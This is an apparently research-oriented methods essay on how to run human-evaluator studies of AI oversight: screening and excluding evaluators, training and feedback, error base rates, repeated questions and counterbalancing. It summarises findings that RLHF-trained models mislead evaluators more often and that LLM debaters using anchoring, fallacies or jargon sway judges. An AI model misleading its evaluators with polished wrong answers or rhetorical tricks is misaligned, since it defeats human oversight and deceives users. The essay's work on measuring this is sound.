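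Removing evaluators may also distort a comparison between two models, depending on how those evaluators would have responded to each. Suppose 20% of recruits approve everything, and the rest are more easily misled by a model after RLHF than before it.

| False positive rate | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who stay (80%) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Blind approvers (20%) | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
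| Everyone | 44% | 60% | 16 points |

Screening lowers both rates and makes the rise look larger, because the blind approvers had no room to get worse. In general, if r is the share of people removed and D is the difference between the two models, then

D for everyone = (1 − r) × D for those who stay + r × D for those removed.

Screening leaves the comparison between models undistorted only if approval of wrong answers rises by the same amount, D, among the people removed and the people kept. Screening can also make the rise look too small. Suppose the people removed are trusting but still notice some errors, and approve 50% of the first model's clumsy wrong answers and 90% of the second model's polished ones. The rise for everyone would then be 24 percentage points, but a study of only the 80% who stayed would report 20.

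The same arithmetic shows roughly how much screening could have affected the results of Wen and colleagues, who kept 35 of 45 readers. With the general reward, the false positive rate among those 35 rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. If the ten dropped readers had approved every answer, and had each judged as many answers as the others, the rates for all 45 would have been 58.5% and 76.8%. The rise would shrink from 23.5 to 18.3 points, which is still too large for blind agreement among the dropped readers to account for the result.

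Ten verdicts are also too few to show that someone is approving answers without reading them. On a test with five right and five wrong answers, an evaluator who reads every argument, approves 90% of right answers and is misled by 70% of wrong ones will approve all ten about one time in ten. A study of misleading models most needs to keep evaluators like this. Written reasons help to distinguish them from people who click "correct" without reading, and Wen and colleagues did look at their evaluators' reasons.

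Practice items that all come from the model before RLHF are a problem, and screening with them makes it worse by selecting people who are good at catching that model's mistakes. Using equal numbers of outputs from the models before and after RLHF would avoid this.

Screening can still be useful, for example to a company that tests its raters in the same way and wants to know how often those who pass are misled. Someone studying ordinary users will want the rate for everyone. Researchers could estimate both rates by including a small random sample of people who fail the screening in the main study and reporting their verdicts separately.

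### Exclusions after the experiment has begun

Researchers can also drop people after random assignment, when participants have already seen the treatment (whatever the experiment varies between groups), but this is riskier than screening beforehand. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and removing people for something the treatment may have influenced can undo that.

Suppose half of the evaluators in a study are careful and approve 20% of wrong answers, and half are hasty and approve 60%. The researchers randomly assign them to a model that writes short answers or to one that writes long answers. The models are equally convincing, so the false positive rate is 40% in both groups. Afterwards, the researchers ask what the answers said and drop everyone who has forgotten. All the careful people remember. Of the hasty ones, 80% remember the short answers, but only 20% remember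 the long ones. The false positive rates among those who are left are

short answers: (0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%) / 0.9 ≈ 38%

long answers: (0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%) / 0.6 ≈ 27%.

The model with long answers now seems eleven points less misleading than the other model, although the two are equally misleading, because the check removed most of the hasty evaluators from its group and few from the other group.

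Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of bias can have any size and go in either direction. They demonstrate it with an MTurk experiment about a Colorado judge. Half of the participants learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for her by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split participants by how close they felt to the judge politically, which they had measured after the treatment. Among those who felt close to her, the news now seemed to raise support by 0.26 points, and among the rest it seemed to lower it by 0.46. The news had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it, and the two groups were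 no longer comparable.

The practice is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 46.7% of them, researchers had dropped participants or adjusted their analysis based on something the treatment might have affected. They had dropped participants in about a quarter of the 75 studies.

Researchers sometimes defend such exclusions by showing that similar numbers of people failed the check in each group. Montgomery and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because different kinds of people may have failed in each group, and a difference in failure rates may be real even if it is not statistically significant.

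If every evaluator judges both models, dropping a person doesn't unbalance the comparison, because it removes that person's verdicts on both. The imbalance returns if researchers drop individual verdicts, such as those given in under 20 seconds. A model whose wrong answers look obviously right will get more quick approvals, so this rule will delete evidence that evaluators miss its errors.

A study of lie detection shows how much can depend on such choices. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, recruited 493 people on Prolific to decide whether written statements were true, with help from a fictitious AI lie detector. They randomly assigned participants to a detector that was right 54% of the time or one that was right 89% of the time. Then they excluded 120 people:

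- 66 had failed to set two sliders to given positions during the task. Some participants complained that the sliders shifted after they had submitted their answers, so the researchers allowed an error of two points.
- 52 could not recall the detector's accuracy after the task.
- 2 had given the same answer many times in a row.

The second rule is the most troubling, because the detector's accuracy was the treatment. People may find one of the two figures easier to remember, or may pay more attention to a detector that is usually right, so those who remembered 54% may differ from those who remembered 89%. The slider check also came after assignment, though it is harder to see how the detector's accuracy would have affected it. The exclusions also left the study with 373 people, although the researchers had calculated beforehand that they needed 454.

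Loconte and colleagues repeated the analysis with everyone included, and their broader findings held up. In both samples, people departed most from the detector's judgement when it confidently called a statement a lie. But the interaction between the detector's stated accuracy, confidence and verdict was no longer significant at the study's threshold of 0.01. Its test statistic fell from 4.18 to 2.88, which would still have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. Loconte and colleagues take the change as a sign that attention matters, but it could equally be a product of the exclusions, and the data are not enough to tell which.

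The simplest protection is to run every check before random assignment and keep everyone afterwards. For researchers who need to know the treatment's effect on attentive people, Nakamura and Imai offer a statistical method that estimates it without dropping anyone. The method needs at least three checks whose errors are independent. When they applied it to the 2011 survey, they estimated that the treatment changed attentive people's answers by 48 percentage points, compared with 36 points for all participants and 40 for those who had passed all four checks. By these estimates, exclusion had recovered only part of the difference, though their uncertainty ranges overlap.

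Questions asked before a treatment can change how people react to it (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*). In an oversight study, an early skill test full of planted errors might make evaluators more wary and lower the false positive rate for the next hour. Researchers can weaken this effect by holding the test in a separate session some days earlier. Some people will not come back, but they will have left before anyone assigned them to a group, so their absence cannot make the groups unequal.

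## Warm-up items, practice and feedback

A skill test held before the main study is also a lesson. Evaluators learn from the items they judge, whether or not the researchers meant to teach them anything, and what they learn affects the verdicts that count. A warm-up can do four things:

- It can teach the interface, such as where to find the passage or how to run a program.
- It can teach the task, meaning what mistakes to look for and how to find them. This usually requires showing evaluators the right answers.
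- It can teach evaluators how often the model is wrong, and so how suspicious to be.
- It can supply data for screening.

Practice items chosen for one purpose may have other effects as well. For example, ten items chosen to explain the buttons will also give evaluators a first impression of the model's error rate.

### Training and selecting with the same items

If researchers show the right answers during a warm-up and also select evaluators by their scores on it, they confuse skill with speed of learning. Suppose that Ana is right 70% of the time from the first item to the last. Ben guesses on the first five items, works out what to look for, and is right 85% of the time from then on. Over ten items, Ana can expect to score 7 and Ben

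5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.85 = 6.75.

Ana looks slightly better, although Ben will be right far more often in the main study. Some early mistakes may also come from misreading the screen, which is unrelated to either kind of ability.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, separated training from selection. They hired 30 people through Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral, to judge debates and consultancies about QuALITY passages the judges could not read. In the first week, each person answered 24 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 different questions without seeing the answers, and the researchers chose their judges using only the second week's results. The training questions came from an easier part of the dataset than the questions in the main study, because the researchers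 wanted to know whether judges trained on easy questions with known answers could handle hard questions without known answers.

For the same reason, they did not select judges by accuracy. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations were poor, which left 21. They later found that accuracy would have ranked people in much the same way. This is reassuring about their panel, but the method is risky when a model is very misleading, because a person who sees through an argument that fools nearly everyone else will have the lowest agreement score.

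A proper scoring rule also does little good if people don't understand it. During training, the interface displayed a score that rewarded honest confidence, but many judges concluded that they should always claim to be as certain as possible. The researchers removed the score and had everyone play an online calibration game for one to two hours, paid at the normal rate of $35 an hour. In the main study, the judges were, if anything, underconfident about debates.

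### Practice in two debate studies

Khan and colleagues then spent five weeks trying different models, prompts and argument lengths on their judges, in seven batches of questions. They then ran the test phase, with 47 questions per judge over four weeks. After the first week of training, the researchers never showed judges another correct answer, to limit learning during the experiment.

The judges were still very experienced when the test phase began. The seven batches produced 2,362 verdicts, or about 112 per judge, so with the 48 earlier questions a typical judge had already answered around 160. Even without being told the correct answers, a judge can learn from this practice how the debaters tend to argue and which quotations to trust.

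Michael and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants took turns as judges and debaters, so the judges had also practised defending wrong answers. Everyone saw the correct answer after every debate. The researchers helped people improve as fast as possible because they wanted to know how well debate works when all sides do their best, and they had time to collect only a few hundred debates.

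| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19, who also debated | 21, selected from 30 |
| Correct answers shown | After every debate | Only for the first 24 questions |
| Accuracy, human advisers | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% | Not tested |
| Accuracy, AI advisers | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

The difference between the two results for AI debate, 78% and 88%, is weak evidence about the effect of training. Khan and colleagues used a newer model, picked its most persuasive arguments from up to 16 attempts, and had different judges and questions.

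In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges' accuracy in debates they read without taking part stayed between 86% and 92%. This doesn't show whether judges improved over time, because each batch had new questions and the researchers kept changing the models and prompts. Judges could have improved while the debates became harder. Such improvement is less likely to have distorted the comparison between debate and consultancy, because every judge worked on a mix of both in the test phase and any general improvement would have helped both. Judges had practised slightly more with debates, since one of the seven batches, with 336 verdicts, contained no consultancies.

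Timing is a bigger problem for Michael and colleagues, who collected human debates from February 2023 but added consultancies only in June and AI advisers in July. With human advisers, debate's advantage over consultancy only just remained significant (p = 0.049) in a check that allowed for differences between judges, but not for how much experience a judge had at the time. Months of judging debates may have made judges better at consultancies too, but they had less practice with that format.

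They also held regular feedback sessions, where the group discussed debates that had gone wrong. By then the participants knew human debates well, so most of the discussion was about consultancies and AI advisers. Coaching probably does not explain why human debate did better than human consultancy, since consultancy got more of it.

Tips for judges may partly explain the results with AI advisers. One tip was to ask the AI for a summary of the whole story, because a model arguing for the wrong answer might give away the right one. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% where it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was simply bad at lying, but the judges had also learned some of its habits. That knowledge would help much less against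 a model that lies consistently.

### Does training make evaluators better or only stricter?

Debate studies cannot answer this question, because they did not randomly assign some judges to go without training. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, compared trained and untrained people on a related task. They asked MTurk workers to say whether short stories, news articles and recipes were the work of a person or of GPT-3, then a leading language model. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, which is what they would have scored by guessing. New groups then got one of three kinds of training before judging five texts each:

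- Instructions described which features were useful, such as repetition and factual mistakes, and which were misleading, such as grammar and style.
- Examples gave people three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation.
- Comparisons put each of these three texts next to one from the opposite source and asked which was the machine's.

Accuracy rose to 52%, 55% and 53%, respectively, and only the improvement from examples was statistically significant. The published figures also let us separate sensitivity from criterion. Because GPT-3 wrote half of the texts, the share of human texts that people called human is 2M − (1 − R), where R is the share of machine texts they identified and M is the share of all texts they called human. The table averages the three kinds of text, and treats a judgment of "human" as approval and a machine text as a wrong output.

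| Training | Human texts called human | Machine texts called human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 64% | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Instructions | 65% | 61% | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Examples | 61% | 50% | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Comparisons | 55% | 50% | 0.13 | −0.06 |

Examples and comparisons both reduced false positives from 64% to 50%, so that measure alone doesn't show which worked better. Comparisons mostly made people more suspicious, and they also rejected many more human texts. Examples improved sensitivity more, though at 0.27 it was still very low. Examples also raised the share of "definitely" answers from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points.

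Three practice texts is very little training. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. A randomly chosen group was told the right answer after each pair, while the others saw their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the other group 55.4%.

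Greater suspicion cannot explain this difference. Every pair contained exactly one machine text, so nobody could gain by calling everything machine-written. For a choice between two items, sensitivity is

d' = √2 × z(share correct),

where √2 appears because people compare two impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. This gives about 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it.

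The feedback group improved over the session, with the odds of a right answer rising by about 5% with each pair in the statistical model. At that rate, someone who averaged 65% would start at roughly 55% and end at 74%, although the observed scores fluctuated a lot. People who got no feedback did not measurably improve by doing more items.

Feedback seems to have worked largely by correcting false beliefs. Without it, several people were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they kept using a rule that favored the wrong answer, and fewer than half of the answers given with the highest confidence were right. With feedback, people who felt certain were usually right. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, so feedback had taught people when to be confident without making them less confident overall.

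All the machine texts came from one version of GPT-4o, so people may have learned that model's style. Recognising a machine's style is also different from finding a mistake in an answer, because a wrong answer may look the same as a right one.

The evidence on real mistakes is less encouraging. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how each task had turned out, but their confidence still did not match their results. They had only six tasks, each lasting several minutes, so they got far less feedback than people who judged 17 pairs of short texts. They could also learn from the outcome that they had missed something, but not necessarily how they could have found it.

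### Learning how often to expect a mistake

Many studies make half of the answers wrong, which gives researchers plenty of mistakes to analyse. In real use, a good model may be wrong much less often, and evaluators who know this have good reason to approve more readily. If all mistakes by the evaluator are equally costly, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

c = −ln(share right / share wrong) / d'.

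Here is what this means for an evaluator with a sensitivity of 1.5 who always uses the best criterion:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Right outputs approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 95% | 57% |
| 10% | 99% | 76% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in all three rows, but the false positive rate more than triples. A study where half the answers are wrong could therefore make evaluators look much better at stopping mistakes than they would be at work.

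People do shift in this direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students made this slightly worse, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often.

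Epping and colleagues then tested whether feedback could change this, with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers and were mixed in with the rest. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. Of the images with feedback, 20% did in one version and 50% in the other.

When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, users missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, as a change of criterion would produce. The higher share also meant that 30% of all the images users saw were cancerous, instead of 20%. Only the feedback images counted towards prizes, so users who wanted to win had a good reason to treat each cell as equally likely to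 be cancerous or healthy.

Balanced feedback is useful to a company that wants to miss fewer cancerous cells, but it biases a study meant to predict how people will oversee a model, because evaluators bring the suspicion they learned in practice to the main task.

Results about blood cells may not apply to AI answers, and there is little direct evidence about AI mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can be enough to make people less careful. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed beforehand said they stopped checking an AI once it seemed to be doing a good job.

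Besides shifting their criterion, evaluators who expect no mistakes may stop looking for them, which would also lower their sensitivity. The table above holds only if evaluators examine every output equally carefully.

Reweighting the results afterwards, as Wen and colleagues did to match the full dataset, does not solve the problem because it assumes that evaluators would have judged each kind of output the same way if they had seen a different mix. Using a realistic mix is more reliable but takes more evaluator time. To observe 100 wrong answers at three minutes per verdict, researchers need 2,000 verdicts (100 hours) when 5% of answers are wrong, compared with 200 verdicts (ten hours) when half are wrong. A compromise is to give most evaluators the balanced mix and a randomly chosen group a mix with few mistakes, to estimate how much the false positive rate depends on the mix.

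Asking for probabilities helps as well, because researchers can then adjust for a different error rate. Suppose an evaluator used to a half-wrong mix is 60% sure that an answer is wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If only one answer in five is wrong, the odds should be a quarter of that, or 0.375 to 1, and the evaluator should be only 27% sure. Epping and colleagues used a more flexible version of this correction, which they fitted to the images with known answers:

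ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, α makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. They corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average again. In the version with 20% cancerous feedback images, this reduced misses to about 9%, compared with 28% for a majority vote on yes-or-no answers, with only about 3% false alarms. But correcting individuals alone raised their misses to around 60%, probably because an honest probability of cancer is seldom above 50% when cancer is rare. No such correction can show how carefully someone would have looked if they had expected fewer mistakes.

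Evaluators can also learn too much about the mix of honest and dishonest consultants. A judge who knows that exactly half are lying, and has believed the first several, has reason to doubt the rest. Khan and colleagues therefore assigned each consultant's side at random instead of giving every judge an equal number of honest and dishonest ones. Judges could still learn the average share of liars, but they could not work out how many were left.

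### Do trained evaluators still resemble real ones?

One objection to training is that it changes the judgement the study is meant to measure. Most chatbot users have never seen a list of typical chatbot mistakes with explanations. If training raises evaluators' sensitivity to such mistakes, the study will underestimate how often ordinary users are misled.

Untrained evaluators make some mistakes because they don't understand the interface, and those mistakes aren't evidence about oversight, but there are probably few of them if the interface is simple. Milička and colleagues gave everyone one practice pair with comments on how the task worked. The group without feedback did not improve after that, as it should have if people were still getting used to the screen. In Khan and colleagues' test phase, only 3–4% of judges' wrong answers came from clicking the answer they didn't mean to choose.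 These judges had had about seven weeks of training and practice, so the share could be higher among beginners.

Correcting false beliefs about AI in a warm-up, however, would remove part of what a study of ordinary users should measure. Some of Clark and colleagues' untrained workers thought that a machine could not write grammatically or describe a pirate's feelings for his family. Ordinary users may have similar misconceptions, even if the particular ones change as models improve.

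A warm-up can teach every evaluator the interface without teaching the task. Researchers can use items whose answers are obvious, such as a sum that is plainly wrong, and tell evaluators that these items do not reflect how often the model makes mistakes. How much more training to give depends on whom the evaluators represent. Researchers studying RLHF raters should give evaluators the same training and feedback as those raters get. Researchers studying the best possible oversight have good reason to coach evaluators as much as Michael and colleagues did. If it is unclear which group matters, researchers can randomly assign half of the evaluators to training with answers and report the results for both groups.

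### What to report about a warm-up

Clark and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the instructions and training they gave their evaluators. For an oversight study, readers need several further details to interpret a false positive rate:

- How many practice items did evaluators judge, and which model wrote the outputs?
- What share of the practice outputs was wrong, what share was wrong in the main study, and what did the researchers tell evaluators about either?
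- Did evaluators see the right answers, with or without explanations, and did this continue during the main study?
- Did the researchers use the same items for training and selection?
- How much experience did evaluators have with each model or format by the time their verdicts counted?
- How did approval of right and wrong outputs change from the first items to the last?

The last item needs no extra data, because researchers already know the order in which evaluators saw the questions. If the order was random and evaluators approved a smaller share of wrong outputs over time but a steady share of right ones, they were still learning to find mistakes during the main study. If both shares fell, they were mostly becoming more suspicious.

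## Showing each evaluator a question only once

Practice on one question can help an evaluator with the next, probably most when the question is repeated. For example, an evaluator might judge an old model's answer about a story in the morning and a new model's answer to the same question in the afternoon. By then the evaluator knows the story better and may remember which option seemed right. Wen and colleagues therefore never gave anyone a question twice, and several other oversight studies follow the same rule or a stricter one.

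The full argument for the rule has three premises:

- People judge a question differently when they meet it again.
- The difference can favour one model over the other.
- Randomising the order, or waiting between the two encounters, does not fully remove the problem.

Wen and colleagues did not test any of them.

### What a second encounter does

The closest evidence comes from radiology, where researchers often ask the same doctor to read the same image under two conditions. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues, in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, asked 24 radiologists to judge the position of a catheter in 40 chest X-rays. One to three days later, the radiologists judged 20 of these images again, mixed with 20 new ones. They repeated their earlier answer slightly less often for images they recognised than for those they did not, though the difference was not significant. If memory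 had guided the second reading, they should have repeated it more often for the images they recognised.

This result suggests that a second look doesn't always matter, but the task was very different from judging a model's answer. One look at an X-ray teaches someone little about a catheter's position that would help on a second look. In contrast, a reader who ran out of time on a long passage can search the rest of it the second time, and a programmer who has found an input that breaks one program can immediately try it on the next program for the same problem.

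Evaluators can also recognise a case without remembering anything useful about it. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read ten chest X-rays and returned at least a day later to read twelve more. Half of the later images were follow-up X-rays of patients from the first session. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before and 20% of those they had not, which gives a d' of about 0.8. But they correctly recalled a patient's made-up name or place in the sequence in only 5 of 396 cases. Identical images would probably have been easier to recognise.

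*Diagnostic accuracy of mammography readers and their memory performance have no correlation* (2010) compared eight radiologists and found that those with better memories for cases were not more accurate overall. This does not establish that repeated exposure is harmless, because remembering a particular case could still help any of them with that case.

Seeing a question again could also make an evaluator less accurate, if someone who approved a wrong answer approves it again just to be consistent. The rule applies either way, because any change in the verdict is a problem if it affects the two models differently. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate, so in a study like theirs, a second verdict on the same question would mostly test memory.

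### Why a balanced order is not enough

Suppose evaluators who see each question once misjudge 40% of the old model's outputs and 55% of the new model's, a true rise of 15 percentage points. Now suppose they judge both models' answers to every question, and seeing a question a second time lowers their error rate by 10 points.

| Order | Errors on old model | Errors on new model | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
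| Each question seen once | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Old model always first | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| New model always first | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Half of evaluators in each order | 35% | 50% | 15 points |

If the new model always comes second, two thirds of the rise disappears. An oversight study can easily end up with this order, because the old model's outputs exist first. Fixed orders also occur in medicine. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) examined 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the results. In 15 of them, every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the order.

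The usual remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to have half of the evaluators start with each model. Tossing a coin for each evaluator achieves this on average, but can produce an uneven split in small studies. With six evaluators, there is a 22% chance that at least five of them start with the same model. Alternating the order is safer, and 22 of the 68 experiments did this.

But balancing the order recovers the true rise only if a second look changes errors by the same amount for both models. Suppose evaluators repeat their first verdict on half of the questions, where both models gave the same answer. Whichever model comes second, its error rate moves halfway towards the other's, to 47.5%. The measured rise is 7.5 points in both orders, half the true rise, so averaging them does not help.

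In general, if D is the true rise, g₁ the reduction in errors when the new model comes second, and g₂ the reduction when the old model does, a balanced order measures

D − (g₁ − g₂) / 2.

In the table, both reductions are 10 points, so they cancel. With repeated verdicts, g₁ is 7.5 and g₂ is −7.5, which leaves 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points.

Researchers studying misleading models have particular reason to expect such an imbalance. A clumsy wrong answer may alert the evaluator to a mistake that is harder to notice in the polished version, while a polished wrong answer may persuade the evaluator of something false, so that the clumsy version then looks right. In the example, comparing the two orders would not reveal the problem, since both give 7.5 points. Comparing only the first verdicts on each question would reveal it, because these still differ by the full 15 points, but researchers who trust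 only first verdicts have no reason to collect second ones.

### What should not repeat

"Only once" can refer to several things, and each version of the rule leaves something that can still carry over.

| What an evaluator never sees twice | What this prevents | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same output | Remembering the verdict on that text | The question, if another model also answered it |
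| The same question | Remembering which answer seemed right | The passage, if it has several questions |
| The same passage | Knowing the story already | The kinds of mistake a model makes |
| The same kind of error | Looking for a bug because the last program had it | General practice with the task |

The difference between questions and passages matters for QuALITY, which has several questions about each text. Suppose an evaluator judges 14 different questions, each equally likely to come from any of 100 passages. The chance that no passage repeats is

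0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × … × 0.87 ≈ 39%,

so there is a 61% chance that the evaluator meets at least one familiar text, even though no question repeats.

Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about each story, so no one worked on the same story twice. Their judges could not read the stories, and the advisers' quotations could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Wen and colleagues' readers could read the whole passage, so they had more to gain from seeing it again. The stricter rule is easy to follow if there are plenty of passages, because researchers only need to assign work by passage instead of by question.

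Keeping evaluators from meeting the same kind of error twice is much harder. Researchers would have to classify every wrong output beforehand, and many outputs are wrong in more than one way. Researchers may not want to stop evaluators from learning to recognize these errors anyway, since people who oversee a model at work will also learn which errors it tends to make.

Such learning can still affect one model more than another. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists rated the quality of CT images, and their dislike of one algorithm's images grew as the reviews went on. In an oversight study, a similar change would make the measured gap between two models depend on how many outputs each person judged. Randomizing the order of outputs does not remove this effect, but researchers can check whether the gap grows or shrinks from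 the first items to the last.

### Dividing the questions between groups

Counterbalanced assignment lets every evaluator judge both models without seeing any question twice. With four questions and two groups of evaluators, it looks like this:

| Question | Group 1 judges | Group 2 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old model's answer | New model's answer |
| 2 | New model's answer | Old model's answer |
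| 3 | Old model's answer | New model's answer |
| 4 | New model's answer | Old model's answer |

Both models face all four questions, so neither gets an easier set. Each group judges two outputs from each model, so a careless group affects both models equally. Suppose again that the true error rates are 40% for the old model and 55% for the new one, but that group 2's error rate is 10 points higher for both. The old model's rate is then 40% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, averaging 45%. The new model's is 55% and 65%, averaging 60%, so the difference is still 15 points.

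The drawback is that different people judge the two answers to any one question. In the example, the error rate on question 1 is 40% for the old model and 65% for the new one, a gap of 25 points, while the gap on question 2 is only 5 points. The gaps differ only because group 2 judged the new model's answer to one question and the old model's answer to the other, so treating question 1 as an especially misleading case would mistake a difference between groups for a difference between questions.

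The overall comparison avoids this problem as long as the groups do not differ in ways that matter for particular questions. If group 1 included several doctors and questions 1 and 3 were about medicine, the old model's medical mistakes would be judged more strictly than the new model's. Random assignment to groups makes this unlikely in a large study. Wen and colleagues' study used a looser version, random assignment without repeats. This avoids fixed groups, but an evaluator may get more outputs from one model, or harder questions from it.

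Any version of the rule also uses up questions. Khan and colleagues kept the same judges throughout, so they needed new questions for every experiment, and they acknowledge that these may have varied in difficulty. Hiring new judges would have let them reuse the questions, but they would have lost the experience the original judges had built up.

A between-subjects design goes further and shows each evaluator only one of the two models. Nothing an evaluator learns from one model, including what style to expect, can then affect verdicts on the other. However, this design needs more evaluators, because different people judge each model and the differences between them add noise to the comparison.

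### Waiting for evaluators to forget

Medical researchers often let the same reader judge a case twice, with a gap called a washout period between the two readings. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, recommends at least four weeks between sessions that use the same cases, and asks for supporting data if researchers choose a different gap. It also notes that repeating cases is attractive because a study gets the most statistical power from a given number of cases when every reader judges every case.

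The length of the gap varies widely between studies. Of the 68 experiments that Haygood and colleagues reviewed, 52 reported whether they had used a gap. Six of these had none, and only 19 had a gap of four weeks or longer. The longest was two years. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* used a gap of just over two weeks, in line with guidelines from the College of American Pathologists, and *Bringing light to the reading room* used one of more than six months.

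The evidence on forgetting gives some support to the four-week figure. According to Haygood and colleagues, radiologists who have seen 20 to 40 images recognise them slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and one experiment found no conscious memory left after 50 days. With non-medical pictures, recognition falls sharply over the first month, but people who still remember a picture after a month may also remember it after a year.

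A four-week washout period may be too short for stories and programs. Radiologists see many similar X-rays during the gap, which probably blurs their memory of any one of them, but an evaluator may read only one science-fiction story about a particular alien race all year. Evaluators could also use the gap to look up a passage or discuss a programming problem. A washout period only helps with what people forget, and they may well remember a method for finding bugs.

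People also drop out between sessions. In *Knowledge of cytology results affects the performance of colposcopy*, 71 doctors signed up, but only 38 completed both surveys, which were six weeks apart. If the people who return are more careful than those who leave, the results will reflect careful evaluators more than typical ones. Longer gaps also delay the results, a serious drawback when new models appear every few months.

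A washout period is most useful when researchers need the same person's verdict on both answers to a question, for example to find out which evaluators are influenced by a writing style. They should still balance the order in which evaluators see the answers, and they can test for leftover memory by mixing new questions into the second session. If evaluators are faster or more accurate on the repeated questions than on equally hard new ones, the washout period was too short.

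### Repeating a question on purpose

In some studies, researchers want evaluators to remember the question so that they can compare answers to it. The simplest design shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, as Chatbot Arena does. This shows which answer people prefer, but not whether they would have approved either one alone. If the answers contradict each other, evaluators also learn that at least one is wrong, a warning they would not get from a single answer.

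Other studies collect a verdict before and after advice to measure how the advice changes it. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, so the researchers could see what the second round added.

First verdicts can also reveal changes of mind that cancel out in the final accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where each judge took part in several sessions, accuracy was almost the same before and after consultancies, but many judges had changed their minds. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 75% of the sessions where the consultant was right and in 51% of those where the consultant was wrong. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.65 for telling good advice from bad. Among judges with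 mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

However, factors other than the advice can also affect the second verdict. People may do better the second time because they have thought about the question for longer. Committing to an answer early may also make them defend one they would otherwise have given up. Researchers can measure the effect of extra thinking with a group that answers twice without advice. They can measure the effect of committing early by asking a randomly chosen half of the evaluators for a verdict only at the end.

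The right choice also depends on how people will use the AI. The FDA describes back-to-back readings for software that doctors consult after reading an image themselves, and separate sessions for software whose marks they can see throughout. By the same logic, asking for a first verdict suits a study of reviewers who form their own opinion before they ask a model. It suits a study of ordinary chatbot users less well, because they usually see the model's answer before they have one of their own.

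### One debate per person

Two studies from October 2026 took the rule to its limit and gave each participant a single debate or consultancy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks sway judges. They chose four detective stories with known culprits and had language models argue over whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. In 64 of the 68 dialogues, one side used a trick: anchoring judges on early information, arguing at greater length, committing logical fallacies or using jargon. That side accused the culprit in some dialogues and the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 Prolific participants completed a practice round with feedback and then judged one dialogue.

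The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a trick and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that gap, about 8.5 points, is the average advantage from using a trick. The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

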